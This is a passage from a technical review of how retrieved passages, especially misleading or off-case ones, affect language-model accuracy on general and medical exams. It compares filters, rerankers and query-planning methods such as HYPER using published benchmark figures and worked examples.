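| Qwen3-30B | 73.2% | 72.5% | −0.7 | −0.6 |

The fixed rates reproduce three of the four results closely. Two rates chosen to fit four numbers can't prove that the models were equally easy to mislead, but they show that the pattern doesn't require any difference in resistance. The models' prior knowledge could account for most of the pattern. Size predicts the results less well here, since Qwen3-4B has half as many parameters as Llama 3.1 8B but had more prior knowledge and gained less.

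The 0.7-point loss for Qwen3-30B is small but probably real. It amounts to about 84 questions, and if a tenth of the model's answers had flipped at random, the standard deviation of the change in its score would be 0.3 points.

The medical results fit this explanation less well. On MedQA, single-query retrieval lowered accuracy by 2.4 points for Llama 3.2 3B but only 1.4 for Qwen3-30B, although the larger model had many more right answers to lose. It must have kept a larger share of them, or corrected a larger share of its errors. The loss was larger again for GPT-4.1, the strongest model that Chang and colleagues tested, which fell from 93.0% to 90.8% with the same textbook passages, a net loss of about 28 questions.

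### Lure rates within one model family

The models compared so far come from different developers and differ in training as well as size. Three sizes of Qwen3 were tested on MisleadQA, the set of questions with matched true and false passages. The table uses figures from Wang and colleagues to show how each size performed on the questions it had answered correctly closed-book.

| | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B |
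|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly closed-book | 388 | 454 | 512 |
| **True passage about another case** | | | |
| Kept the gold answer | 55.4% | 64.1% | 71.3% |
| Chose the lure | 18.3% | 17.4% | 24.6% |
| Abstained or chose another wrong option | 26.3% | 18.5% | 4.1% |
| **False passage** | | | |
| Chose the lure | 63.7% | 70.9% | 85.4% |
| Chose the lure with the gold passage also present | 14.7% | 26.0% | 27.5% |

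False passages misled the larger models more often. When the prompt contained no other evidence, this may partly reflect reasonable trust in the text, because nothing in a false passage about a minimum wage, for example, shows that the figure is wrong. But the 14B and 32B models also chose the wrong option that the false passage favoured more often than the 8B model did when the gold passage contradicted the false one.

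*MillStone* (2025) cites a similar result from an older and much larger test, ConflictBank (2024), which contains 533,000 claims with supporting evidence. In that test, larger models were more susceptible to conflicting evidence than smaller ones in the same family.

The result is less clear for passages that are true but describe a different case. The 32B model rarely abstained, so it chose the lure most often but also kept the most correct answers. Without the option to abstain, the 8B model's lure rate could have been anywhere from 18.3% to almost 45%, while the 32B model's could not have exceeded 29%. The larger model might therefore have been harder to mislead if both had been required to answer.

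The set of known questions also differs between the three models. The 32B model's set probably includes more obscure facts, for which the margin between the right answer and the lure may be narrow. A fairer comparison would use only the questions that all three models knew. The 32B model was also compressed, with its parameters stored less precisely.

There was no clear trend with model size in a more artificial test of conflicting evidence either. Carletti, Phillips and colleagues (2026), in *When Text and Numbers Disagree*, gave four Qwen3 models, from 1.7B to 14B, a series of measurements and a written summary that supported opposite forecasts. All four tended to follow the numbers even when the text was right.

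### Irrelevant remarks in medical questions

Stronger models do resist a cruder kind of distraction. *Medical large language models are easily distracted* (Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues, 2025) added one irrelevant sentence to each MedQA question. GPT-4o wrote each sentence using a medical term from a randomly chosen wrong option. Some sentences used the term in a non-medical sense, and others applied it to a bystander.

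In one question, a man smells of alcohol, slurs his speech and has an unsteady gait. The added sentence is about his aunt's friend, who often carries candy because of low blood sugar. GPT-4o treated this as evidence about the patient and chose hypoglycaemia over ethanol intoxication.

Accuracy fell by 1.3% to 17.9%, depending on the model and the type of sentence. The average fall was just under 4% for proprietary models and just under 11% for general-purpose open-weight ones. Models with higher scores on the original questions lost less. Vishwanath and colleagues report $r^2$ values of 0.58 for non-medical uses of a term and 0.49 for bystanders, which correspond to correlations of about −0.76 and −0.70 between original accuracy and loss. Since the stronger models had more correct answers to lose, they must have lost a considerably smaller share of them.

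However, original accuracy is not the same as size, and models of equal size differed in how well they resisted misleading passages. Of two medical models built from Llama 3 8B, only one was significantly more resistant than the base model.

The result is also weak evidence about how retrieved passages affect models. Vishwanath and colleagues separately gave the models excerpts from the textbook *Harrison's Principles of Internal Medicine*, and accuracy changed by between −10.3% and +1.9%. The accuracy a model lost with the inserted sentences explained less than a fifth of the variation in the accuracy it lost with the textbook excerpts. Ignoring a remark about an aunt's friend is easier than recognising that an accurate description of a disease doesn't fit the patient.

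### Documents with the wrong answer

*RAGSTRESS* (Yang, Ma and Du, 2026) tested whether a model's closed-book score predicts how well it resists false documents, using 700 questions from the MMLU exam. For each question in the full exam, the language model Claude 3 Haiku wrote a short article that included the question, its options and the correct answer. It then wrote altered versions, some giving a plausible wrong answer in the same confident tone. A search returned five documents at a time.

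| Model | Closed-book | Correct documents | False documents | All versions mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.7% | 99.4% | 52.2% | 82.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.1% | 100.0% | 29.9% | 81.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.6% | 99.7% | 74.7% | 95.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.1% | 99.9% | 50.4% | 91.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.3% | 98.6% | 27.2% | 74.7% |

With correct documents, the 8B model scored within 1.4 points of the best model, so even a small model can use a passage that effectively gives the answer. The gaps between models were wider when the documents were false.

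The models ranked differently with false documents than they did closed-book. Qwen3-32B scored 4.5 points higher than Claude Opus 4.6 closed-book, but 45 points lower with false documents. Llama's score fell by only 15 points, but its closed-book score was already low and it ended close to the 25% expected from guessing, so the small drop does not show that it resisted the false documents.

Some of the closed-book scores are suspiciously low. Llama 3.1 8B scored 42.3% here but 75.0% on MMLU's medical questions in Chang and colleagues' tests. Yang and colleagues' program took the first A, B, C or D in a response as the answer, so it could misread responses that began with an explanation. If that also lowered Opus's score, Opus may actually have known more than Qwen. The contrast between Opus and Sonnet would remain, because Sonnet had the highest closed-book score and still lost far more with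 false documents than Opus did.

In Yang and colleagues' tests, Llama scored 94%, more than twice its closed-book score, when given documents that supposedly contained only uninformative filler, so many of those documents must still have revealed the answer. This undermines their conclusion that models can easily set aside off-topic documents.

The size comparison is also limited, partly because Anthropic doesn't publish the sizes of its Claude models. Among the open-weight models, accuracy with false documents rose from 27.2% at 8 billion parameters to 29.9% at 32 billion and 50.4% for DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion. But DeepSeek R1 was also trained to reason at length before answering, so its higher accuracy may not come from size.

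### Frontier models with and without search

The newest models still do better on very hard questions when they have tools. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 expert-level questions from many fields, and developers often publish one score with tools and another without. The table combines developers' figures collected by the trade magazine R&D World (2026) and the software company Vellum.

| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain |
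|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 41.4% | 52.2% | 10.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8% | 57.9% | 8.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.6% | 63.6% | 7.0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 57.8% | 63.8% | 6.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59.0% | 64.5% | 5.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.9% | 65.0% | 4.1 |

The gain shrinks almost steadily as the score without tools rises, much as it did on MMLU-Pro. It stays positive, probably because even the best of these models missed 39% of the questions without tools and so had many errors to correct.

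These gains can't be attributed to search alone. *Humanity's Last Exam*, a page summarising Anthropic's setup for Mythos Preview, lists web search, page fetching and code execution as tools. The model could also condense its earlier work and continue, using up to 3 million tokens in total. Running code can solve a calculation without retrieval, and working for longer might help by itself.

Anthropic blocked known web pages that discuss the exam and marked an answer wrong if the model had found it on such a page. This makes the score fairer, but it also removes some pages that an ordinary search would return. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share a base model, but The Decoder reports that Fable's safety filters send some requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. The difference between their scores may therefore have nothing to do with how they use evidence.

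Most of the exam is not multiple choice either. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)*, which describes an early version, reports that 24% of the questions are multiple choice. The rest have no fixed options for a passage to favour, though it can still suggest a wrong answer.

The total scores also don't show harmful flips. Counting the flips caused by search would require results for each question from a run with search as the only tool. The closest to this is Arabzadeh and colleagues' test on GPQA Diamond, where live web search raised GPT-5's score by one point.

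### The same model in different tests

Several of these experiments use Llama 3.1 8B, so they show how much the outcome can vary when model size stays constant. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) adds a test on FEVER, a collection of factual claims to check against evidence.

| Test | Passages | Closed-book | With passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, written answers | Sample of Wikipedia | 24.0% | 17.5% |
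| FEVER claims | Retrieved evidence, unaltered | 83.7% | 77.6% |
| MedQA | Medical textbooks | 69.0% | 66.8% |
| MMLU-Pro | Web pages | 44.9% | 46.9% |
| MMLU | Articles with the correct answer | 42.3% | 98.6% |
| MMLU | Articles with a wrong answer | 42.3% | 27.2% |

The changes range from a loss of 15 points to a gain of 56. Not all losses involve lures. The model abstained on every question when Fasolino gave it irrelevant text, although it could answer most of them without any text. Model versions and prompts also differed between tests, and Fasolino used a compressed copy of the model.

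The best-supported claim about size is therefore that larger models generally know more, so ordinary retrieval adds less to what they know and can mislead them on more questions they would otherwise answer correctly. There is also fair evidence that larger models are better at finding the relevant text among irrelevant documents, though a small model can do almost as well when a passage states the answer plainly.

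Larger models are not always better at resisting misleading passages. Within the Qwen3 family, larger models followed false passages more often. An ordinary search is more likely to return true passages about another case, but the comparison for those covers only three models, and its result could change if the models were not allowed to abstain.

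## Detecting and filtering misleading passages

A filter removes retrieved passages before they reach the reader model, without access to the gold answer. It can detect that a passage supports option B, but not that B is wrong. If B is right, the passage is the evidence the search was meant to find.

A filter that uses the model's closed-book answer in place of the gold answer, and rejects every passage that contradicts it, can reject passages that would correct a wrong answer. In the anaemia example, Qwen3-4B's provisional answer was beta-thalassaemia, so the filter would have kept the misleading passage about childhood anaemia and rejected the corrective one about alpha-globin genes. A model that receives only passages that agree with its answer is unlikely to change it, so the filter prevents helpful flips along with harmful ones, and the score stays close to its closed-book level.

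### Six signals

Filters rely on indirect signals. Some use a reranker, a slower model that reads the question and a passage together and reorders the retriever's results. Others test for entailment, which is whether a statement follows from a text.

| Signal | Input | Computation | Output | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Question and passage | A retriever or reranker scores the match | One score per passage | Text about a neighbouring case also matches well |
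| Entailment | Passage, and each option as a statement | A model estimates whether the passage implies or contradicts each statement | A support score per option | The supported option may be wrong |
| Probability change | Question and options, with and without the passage | The reader answers both ways, and the filter subtracts | A shift per option | Misleading passages also cause large shifts |
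| Qualifier match | The question's details, such as age or date, and the passage | A model checks each detail | Match, mismatch or not stated | Passages often omit such details |
| Agreement | All the retrieved passages | The filter compares the options they support | A majority option, or a list of conflicts | Several passages can describe the same wrong case |
| Closed-book confidence | Question and options | The reader answers without passages | The probability of its answer | Models can be confident and wrong |

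Entailment looks like the most direct of these signals, but it did poorly when Hsia and colleagues used it to choose answers. They wrote each candidate as a statement of the form "The answer to the question is…" and computed

$$\text{score} = P(\text{entailed}) - P(\text{contradicted})$$

With Llama 4 Scout, picking the highest-scoring candidate gave accuracies of 78.9%, 83.0% and 59.6% on three sets of general-knowledge questions. Asking the model directly to choose from the list of candidates gave 84.2%, 84.5% and 62.9%. The list always included the right answer, as on an exam. Scoring each candidate separately is probably one weakness of the method, because it never compares two candidates that both have real support.

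### A worked decision

The anaemia question shows how the signals can conflict. Suppose the closed-book probabilities are 0.46 for alpha-thalassaemia (the gold answer), 0.41 for beta-thalassaemia, and 0.05 and 0.08 for the other two options. A search returns five passages, three favouring beta-thalassaemia and two favouring alpha. The table covers three of the five. The passages paraphrase the real textbooks, but all the numbers are invented.

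| | Beta-thalassaemia major: severe anaemia in childhood | Loss of all four alpha genes: severe anaemia in the womb | Beta-chain disorders: onset at 4 to 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance score | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| Entailment score | +0.40 for beta | +0.85 for alpha | −0.60 for beta |
| Alpha and beta probabilities with the passage | 0.24 and 0.66 | 0.72 and 0.18 | 0.62 and 0.22 |
| Passages favouring the same option | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
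| Case fits "at birth" | No | Yes | No |
| **Decision** | **Drop** | **Keep** | **Keep** |

The misleading childhood passage scores higher on both relevance and agreement. The entailment score and the probability change show that it supports beta-thalassaemia, but they also show that the passage on alpha genes supports alpha-thalassaemia in the same way. Closed-book confidence is low, which is normally a reason to trust the retrieved text.

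Only the qualifier check flags the childhood passage. Used alone, though, it would also reject the passage about onset, which is useful because it places beta-chain disorders after birth. A better rule is to drop a passage if it supports an option but describes a case that doesn't fit the question. This filter drops the childhood passage, which meets both conditions, and keeps the onset passage, which counts against an option instead of supporting one.

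If the search had returned only the childhood passage, dropping it would have left the right answer narrowly ahead, 0.46 to 0.41.

### Checking details and counting agreement

The rule above depends on a judgement that models often get wrong. In Wang and colleagues' test, models rejected only 62.4% of passages that were true but about another case. Some systems explicitly prompt a model to make this judgement. *ICA-RAG* (2025), a method for diagnosing diseases, has a model look for conflicts between a patient's details and each document. It keeps only the documents that the model labels as supporting the diagnosis, so it could also discard passages that help by ruling out other diseases.

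Hsia and colleagues check the candidate answers instead of the passages. Their method has three steps.

1. A model lists the requirements in the question, such as a date, a role or a version.
2. For each candidate, it uses the passages to decide whether each requirement is satisfied, violated or not stated, and gives a short reason.
3. It compares the reports on all the candidates and chooses one.

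With Llama 4 Scout, this raised accuracy to 93.3%, 93.6% and 85.5% on the three question sets, compared with 87.4%, 89.6% and 74.2% for ordinary step-by-step reasoning. Replacing the final comparison with a simple count of satisfied and violated requirements removed most of the benefit. The count often produced ties, which the written reasons and a direct comparison could break.

The method may add little to models that already reason at length. On questions where more pages mentioned a near miss than the right answer, it beat step-by-step reasoning by 7.1 to 20.6 points with the standard version of Qwen3-30B. With the reasoning version, it led by 1.0 to 2.9 points, and none of these differences was statistically significant.

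Agreement among passages is a riskier basis for filtering. Hsia and colleagues kept the question, candidate answers and neutral text fixed while shifting the passages' support from the right answer to a near-miss wrong answer. Qwen3-30B then chose the near miss 1.4 to 9.7 times as often, with increases in all 15 combinations of question set and answering method. A filter that favours the answer most passages support would share this weakness.

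*SeCon-RAG* (2025), a defence against planted text, discards documents that a model flags as conflicting with the other documents or with its own knowledge. This makes sense if an attacker has added a few false documents to a reliable collection. But the filter may keep a true passage about another case because it conflicts with nothing, and may discard the only passage with the right answer because it conflicts with most of the other documents and with errors in the model's knowledge.

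### When a filter raises the score

A filter gains accuracy by preventing harmful flips and loses it by preventing helpful ones. As before, let $K$ be the share of questions a model answers correctly closed-book and $U$ the rest, with retrieval making a share $d$ of right answers wrong and a share $h$ of wrong answers right. If a filter prevents a share $a$ of the harmful flips and a share $b$ of the helpful ones, then compared with unfiltered retrieval the score changes by

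$$aKd - bUh$$

The illustrative table uses $d = 5\%$ and $h = 20\%$ for two models that score 80% and 96% closed-book. It assumes that preventing a flip restores the closed-book answer.

| Filter | Harmful flips prevented | Helpful flips prevented | Score, 80% model | Score, 96% model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 80.0% | 92.0% |
| Selective | 75% | 25% | 82.0% | 95.4% |
| Random | 50% | 50% | 80.0% | 94.0% |
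| Poor | 25% | 75% | 78.0% | 92.6% |
| Rejects all contradictions | 100% | 100% | 80.0% | 96.0% |

The poor filter lowers the weaker model's score by two points but slightly raises the stronger model's, because retrieval corrects few of the stronger model's wrong answers and the filter therefore has few corrections to undo. For a strong model, an improvement over unfiltered retrieval is weak evidence that a filter can tell good passages from bad.

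Even the selective filter leaves the stronger model below its closed-book score. The filter would have to prevent more than 87.5% of the harmful flips to beat that score of 96% while losing a quarter of the helpful ones. A fair test therefore needs to compare the filter with both no retrieval and unfiltered passages.

### The distracting effect

Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, proposed a way to measure how strongly an irrelevant passage tempts a model to answer. They tell the model to answer from the passage alone and to output "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage does not contain an answer. For a question $q$ and passage $p$, the distracting effect is

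$$DE_q(p) = 1 - P(\text{NO-RESPONSE} \mid q, p)$$

The model almost certainly abstains when the score is near 0 and almost certainly answers when the score is near 1. Computing the score takes a single pass through the model and generates no text.

Seven models with 3 to 70 billion parameters ranked passages similarly. Amiraz and colleagues report very high rank correlations and conclude that the effect is mostly a property of the passage. However, the scores can differ widely between models. One passage, written to suggest the wrong film for a Willie Nelson song, scored 1.00 with Falcon-3-3B and 0.04 with Llama-3.3-70B. A cut-off chosen for one model may therefore fail for another.

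Passages with higher scores also caused more errors. Amiraz and colleagues gave each model short-answer questions with a passage that contained the answer, then added an irrelevant passage. Accuracy fell by 0.5 to 5.4 points when the added passage scored below 0.2, and by 5.9 to 11.5 points when it scored above 0.8. The 70-billion-parameter model had the smallest drop. In MisleadQA, true passages about another case had almost no effect when the gold passage was also present. However, the passages Amiraz and colleagues added were more varied, and included some that a model had written to suggest wrong answers.

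Better search can make this problem worse. Amiraz and colleagues found that the irrelevant passages a retriever ranked highest were also the most distracting, and that adding a reranker raised the average distracting effect among the top five. They argue that irrelevant text that a strong search system wrongly ranks highly is also likely to mislead the model that reads it. Their results support earlier evidence that stronger retrievers return more distracting passages, although their main comparisons involve one retriever, with and without reranking, and a version of it altered to avoid the answer.

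The finding concerns only the irrelevant passages that a search returns. A better retriever also finds more relevant ones, so it can still improve accuracy overall.

The distracting effect cannot filter out misleading passages on its own. Amiraz and colleagues used the gold answer to exclude relevant passages before computing scores. Without that step, a passage that contains the right answer would also score near 1, because the model would rightly respond. They used the measure to pick difficult examples for fine-tuning, where the gold answers are known.

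### Changes in the model's confidence

Another approach measures how a passage changes the probability of an answer. *InfoGain-RAG* (2025) defines a document's information gain as

$$\text{DIG}(d \mid x) = p(y \mid x, d) - p(y \mid x)$$

where $x$ is the question, $d$ the document and $y$ the correct answer. A negative value identifies a harmful document, but only someone who knows $y$ can compute it. *InfoGain-RAG* therefore uses it to label training data. Among documents retrieved for 110,000 trivia questions, about 70,000 raised the correct answer's probability by more than 0.5, about 150,000 lowered it by more than 0.2, and 1.2 million made almost no difference.

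A small reranker then learned to predict these labels from the question and document alone. It improved exact-match accuracy by 17.9% over ordinary retrieval on Natural Questions, a set of short-answer questions. Training can teach a reranker which kinds of text usually help, but it may still be unable to identify the correct disease in an unfamiliar medical question.

*SKILL-RAG* (2025) does not need a gold answer because it uses a model trained to report whether it can answer a question. The method splits a document into segments and keeps those that make the reply "Yes, I know" more likely. A misleading passage could easily pass this test. In the worked example, the childhood passage raised the probability of the model's top answer from 0.46 to 0.66 but changed that answer to the wrong one.

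A model's confidence in its closed-book answer can also help decide whether to trust a passage. For *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) wrote 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses and Olympic records, then altered the answers in the accompanying documents. The higher the probability a model assigned to its closed-book answer, the less often it adopted the document's answer. For every 10-point rise in that probability, the adoption rate fell by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject.

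Wu and colleagues used this pattern to choose between two answers. The model answers once with the document and once without it, and the system keeps the answer whose words had the higher average probability. This comparison favours the answer given with the document, because models gave high probabilities to almost everything they wrote with a document in the prompt. A calibrated version therefore compares percentiles, ranking the closed-book answer's average probability against those of other closed-book answers, and the other answer's against those of answers given with documents.

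| Model | No correction | Probability correction | Calibrated correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.5% | 69.3% | 75.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 53.9% | 59.6% | 70.1% |
| Llama 3 | 50.0% | 55.6% | 64.9% |

The scores cover cases where either the document or the closed-book answer was right. For GPT-4o, the calibrated correction cut errors from following a wrong document by about two thirds. But it raised errors from keeping a wrong closed-book answer despite a correct document from 2.1% to 8.5%. Randomly switching back to the closed-book answer at the same 8.5% rate gave an accuracy of only 57.5%, so the probabilities were informative.

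Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often documents are wrong, and Wu and colleagues deliberately included many wrong ones. Their altered documents were also false, whereas an ordinary search more often returns true text about a different case.

### Filters on medical exams

Chang and colleagues tested one reranker and two filters that use a language model, with up to 15 textbook passages in the final prompt. The reranker, the same one Amiraz and colleagues used, reordered 150 passages and kept the top 15.

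For each of 15 passages, MAIN-RAG has a model pick an option based on the passage, then uses a second prompt to ask whether the passage contains enough information to support that choice. The passage's score is the log-probability of "Yes" minus that of "No", and the filter keeps every passage that scores at least the average for the 15. A misleading passage can still score highly. Given the childhood passage, a model would probably pick beta-thalassaemia and then judge the passage to be good support for it. Because the threshold is the average, the filter also keeps at least one passage even if all 15 are bad.

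ITEM-A also starts with 15 passages. A model writes a provisional answer from the passages selected so far, then selects the passages that seem useful for answering or checking the question, and repeats this up to three times. If a misleading passage shapes the provisional answer, the next selection may favour similar passages.

The table shows average accuracy for the four main reader models, and the share of questions for which GPT-4.1 judged the passages useful for reaching the gold answer.

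| Method | MedQA accuracy | MedQA, useful passages | MMLU-Med accuracy | MMLU-Med, useful passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 71.0% | – | 78.6% | – |
| Unfiltered | 69.1% | 30.0% | 77.5% | 48.7% |
| Reranking | 69.9% | 44.1% | 78.8% | 56.8% |
| MAIN-RAG | 69.7% | 28.5% | 78.4% | 46.9% |
| ITEM-A | 68.0% | 25.3% | 76.9% | 43.4% |

Reranking improved slightly on unfiltered retrieval for all four models on both exams, but on MedQA every model still scored below its closed-book score. Roughly half of the sets of passages would have to be useful for retrieval to match closed-book accuracy on MedQA, given how much useful sets helped and the others hurt, but only 44.1% were useful after reranking.

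Almost all of MAIN-RAG's average gain came from the smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B. With the other three models, its scores were within half a point of unfiltered retrieval. ITEM-A lowered the MedQA scores of all four models. Both filters also reduced the share of questions with useful passages, so they removed some good evidence. Chang and colleagues suggest that a diagnosis often depends on several partial clues, each of which looks unnecessary on its own.

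Filtering has done better elsewhere when combined with query rewriting. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) asked 18 medical experts to assess retrieval for 200 questions. Only 22% of the top 16 passages were relevant, and 15% for questions in the style of the US licensing exam. Combining the removal of irrelevant passages with query rewriting improved Llama 3.1 8B's results by 12% on MedMCQA and 8.2% on MedXpertQA, two other medical exams. GPT-4o gained 3.4% and 6.6%. Because these gains reflect both changes, it is unclear how much came from filtering.

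Filtering also cannot supply information that the passages lack. According to the experts' labels for the exam-style questions, all 16 passages together covered 26% of the statements that a correct answer had to contain. Even a perfect filter would leave the other 74% to the model's parametric knowledge.

### Screening the whole set

Won, An and Lee (2026), in *Sieve and Sage*, use a small classifier, the Sieve, to examine all the passages together before a large model, the Sage, reads them. The Sieve estimates the probability that the set contains distracting evidence. If that probability is 0.5 or above, the system abstains without running the Sage. Otherwise the Sage either answers or flags the evidence as insufficient. The Sieve has about one fifty-fourth as many parameters as the Sage, so screening takes little compute.

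Won and colleagues trained the Sieve to distinguish sets of documents with usable evidence from sets that also contain a contradictory document. They also tested it on two other kinds of constructed text: statements that negate the right answer, and passages that move the answer and its context to another subject. The last kind most resembles a true passage about a neighbouring case.

On 491 medical questions, Sieve and Sage gave 140 wrong answers, compared with 319 for DTA-chatQA, a single model trained to abstain. Its overall score was 68.2%, against 29.7% for DTA-chatQA. But abstaining was the correct response to 375 of the questions, so a system that always abstained would have scored 76% if any abstention on those questions counted as correct. On the 116 questions with usable evidence, the published rates imply that Sieve and Sage answered about 46 correctly and DTA-chatQA about 54.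 Abstaining would earn no credit on an exam that requires an answer. Won and colleagues call this question set MedQA but cite the paper that introduced MedMCQA, so its scores should not be compared with other MedQA results.

The Sieve can also help repair a set of documents instead of rejecting it. The system removes each of the top five documents in turn, runs the Sieve on the rest, and passes the cleaned set to the Sage. On general-knowledge questions that the Sieve had flagged, this raised accuracy from 24.7% to 86.7% in one group of 113 questions and from 38.0% to 94.3% in another group of 71.

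These results come from favourable conditions. Won and colleagues define a distracted set as one that contains both a document with the answer and a distracting document, so removing the distracting document still leaves good evidence. They have no category for sets where every influential passage supports a wrong option. In MisleadQA, true passages about another case did the most harm in such sets.

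### Why removing most of the bad passages may not help

In very long prompts, removing half of the misleading passages usually undoes much less than half of the damage. In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) filled prompts of up to 128,000 tokens with one passage that contained the answer and many that did not. Some of the others were "hard" passages, which a search had returned because they resembled the question. The rest were random passages or repeated filler.

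Accuracy fell steeply as the share of hard passages in the added text rose from 0 to 10%, then slowly as the share rose further. For Qwen2.5-7B on Natural Questions with filler, the first 10% caused 58% of the total loss in accuracy, compared with the 10% expected if every hard passage did equal damage.

Gao and colleagues explain this through the way attention divides a fixed total among the tokens in a prompt. Let $p$ be the hard passages' share of the added text. In a simplified model, the attention on the passage with the answer is

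$$\alpha(p) = \frac{1}{1 + (1-p)a + pb + c}, \qquad a = Te^{-\Delta_e}, \quad b = Te^{-\Delta_h}$$

Here $T$ is the number of added tokens, and $c$ is the contribution of the instructions and question. $\Delta_e$ and $\Delta_h$ are how much higher the answer passage scores than easy and hard text, respectively, before the model turns scores into attention weights. $\Delta_h$ is smaller because hard text resembles the question. Both are exponents, so a modest difference between them has a large effect.

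In Llama 3.1 8B, the lead was about 7 to 10 over easy text but only 2 to 3 over hard text. The average gap of 5.83 makes a hard token count about 340 times as much as an easy one, since $e^{5.83} \approx 340$. When 10% of the added text is hard, it accounts for about 97% of the competition:

$$\frac{0.1 \times 340}{0.1 \times 340 + 0.9 \times 1} \approx 0.97$$

For a long prompt, the same formula implies that replacing the first 10% of the filler with hard text reduces attention on the answer passage to about 3% of its original level, and replacing all of it reduces attention to about 0.3%. Replacing nine tenths of the hard text with filler therefore brings attention back to only about 3%. Accuracy does not fall in proportion to attention, but the measured losses follow a curve of the same shape.

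Gao and colleagues then tested filtering directly in two experiments, using prompts with a mix of hard and random passages added. Initially, 80% of the added text was hard in the first experiment and 20% in the second. They removed hard passages in the first and random passages in the second. As the prompts shrank from 131,000 to 47,000 tokens, accuracy improved by almost the same amount in both, which suggests that the gain came from having less text. The results differed only below 47,000 tokens. By 27,000, the added text was 3% hard in the first experiment and 97% hard in the second, and accuracy was higher in the first.

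The effect may be weaker in exam prompts, which are far shorter, with around 15 passages. Suppose the passage with the answer has a lead of 2.5 over hard passages of the same length. By a rough calculation, it would receive about 47% of the attention when there are 14 hard passages, but about 1% when there are 1,000, roughly the number in Gao and colleagues' longest prompts. Their questions also required short written answers, and every prompt contained the evidence.

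Gao and colleagues also tried sharpening the model's attention while it answered, so that the passage with the highest score would receive a larger share. This lowered accuracy at every proportion of hard text, probably because the model had not been trained with sharpened attention. They found no effective remedy once hard passages were in the prompt and recommend a more precise search, even if it finds less of the relevant text.

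## Searching for evidence that separates the options

Filters can only choose among passages that a search has already returned. Other methods use a language model before the search to identify what evidence would settle the question and write queries to find it.

### Three queries for the anaemia question

Chang and colleagues' method, HYPER, does this without any training. The same language model plans the search, writes the queries and answers the question. For "Severe anaemia at birth is a feature of what?", the steps were as follows.

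1. **Provisional answer.** The model reads the question and the options and picks one. It also notes which features separate the leading options, which facts would confirm its choice, and why it prefers that choice. Here Qwen3-4B wrongly picked beta-thalassaemia.
2. **Queries.** From the question and these notes, the model writes three queries. The support query was about beta-thalassaemia major presenting at birth. The distinction query was about how beta- and alpha-thalassaemia differ in infants, including when severe anaemia begins. The feature query should cover the clues in the question whatever the guess, but here it too named beta-thalassaemia major.
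3. **Search.** The retriever returns five passages for each query.
4. **Merging.** A program removes duplicates and ranks each passage $p$ by the sum of its scores over the queries that found it:

$$S(p) = \sum_{q \,:\, p \in R_5(q)} s(q, p)$$

Here $R_5(q)$ is the set of five passages for query $q$. Three lists of five contain at most fifteen passages, which is within the limit, so this sum affects only the order of the passages.

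5. **Final answer.** The model receives the question, the options and the passages, but not its provisional answer or its notes.

The support query, written to back up the model's wrong guess, returned the passage on the loss of all four alpha-globin genes. That passage is about thalassaemia and severe anaemia before birth, so it probably matched the query better than accurate text on beta-thalassaemia could. Only the distinction query returned the passage on when beta-chain disorders appear. With both passages in the prompt, the model corrected its guess.

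### Accuracy and cost

Chang and colleagues compared HYPER with ten alternatives, including the filters and four other ways of changing the query. RRR rewrites the question and options as one query. LC-MQR writes three paraphrases of the question. DMQR searches with the question and up to four kinds of rewrite. HyDE writes eight imaginary passages that answer the question, averages their vectors with the question's, and searches with the result.

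The table gives averages for the four main reader models, along with the share of questions for which GPT-4.1 judged the passages useful.

| Method | MedQA accuracy | MedQA useful | MMLU-Med accuracy | MMLU-Med useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 71.0% | – | 78.6% | – |
| Question as the query | 69.1% | 30.0% | 77.5% | 48.7% |
| RRR | 71.9% | 65.7% | 79.0% | 56.6% |
| LC-MQR | 70.7% | 56.1% | 78.2% | 55.3% |
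| LC-MQR with options | 71.3% | 65.6% | 79.2% | 62.3% |
| DMQR | 71.4% | 61.2% | 79.3% | 56.2% |
| HyDE | 70.4% | 53.4% | 79.1% | 44.9% |
| HYPER without options | 73.1% | 70.6% | 79.9% | 62.4% |
| HYPER | 75.0% | 82.1% | 81.1% | 70.3% |

HYPER had the best average on both exams, and on MedQA it beat all ten alternatives with every reader. Its lead over no retrieval, the more demanding comparison, shrinks as the reader improves. For Qwen3-30B the lead was 1.6 points on MedQA and 0.5 on MMLU-Med, neither statistically significant. GPT-4.1 gained 0.5 points on MedQA, or about six questions. On the broader MMLU-Pro exam, HYPER raised the four-model average, but Qwen3-30B still did better without retrieval.

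Showing the options to the query writer does not fully explain these gains, since it raised LC-MQR's accuracy by only 0.6 points on MedQA and 1.0 on MMLU-Med. HYPER benefits more from the options, as hiding them from its planning step lowered its accuracy by 1.9 and 1.2 points.

Each of the three queries also improved accuracy on average. Accuracy on MedQA fell to 72.4% without the support query's passages, 73.2% without the distinction query's and 73.0% without the feature query's. The figures for MMLU-Med, in the same order, were 79.0%, 80.1% and 80.5%.

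Some of that loss comes from having less text, since dropping a query leaves the reader model with at most ten passages. Qwen3-4B scored 77.9% on MedQA with the full method and 75.6% when Chang and colleagues limited it to nine passages drawn from all three queries. With one query removed, it scored between 73.8% and 74.3%. By this rough comparison, more than half of the drop came from the shorter prompt and the rest from the missing kind of evidence.

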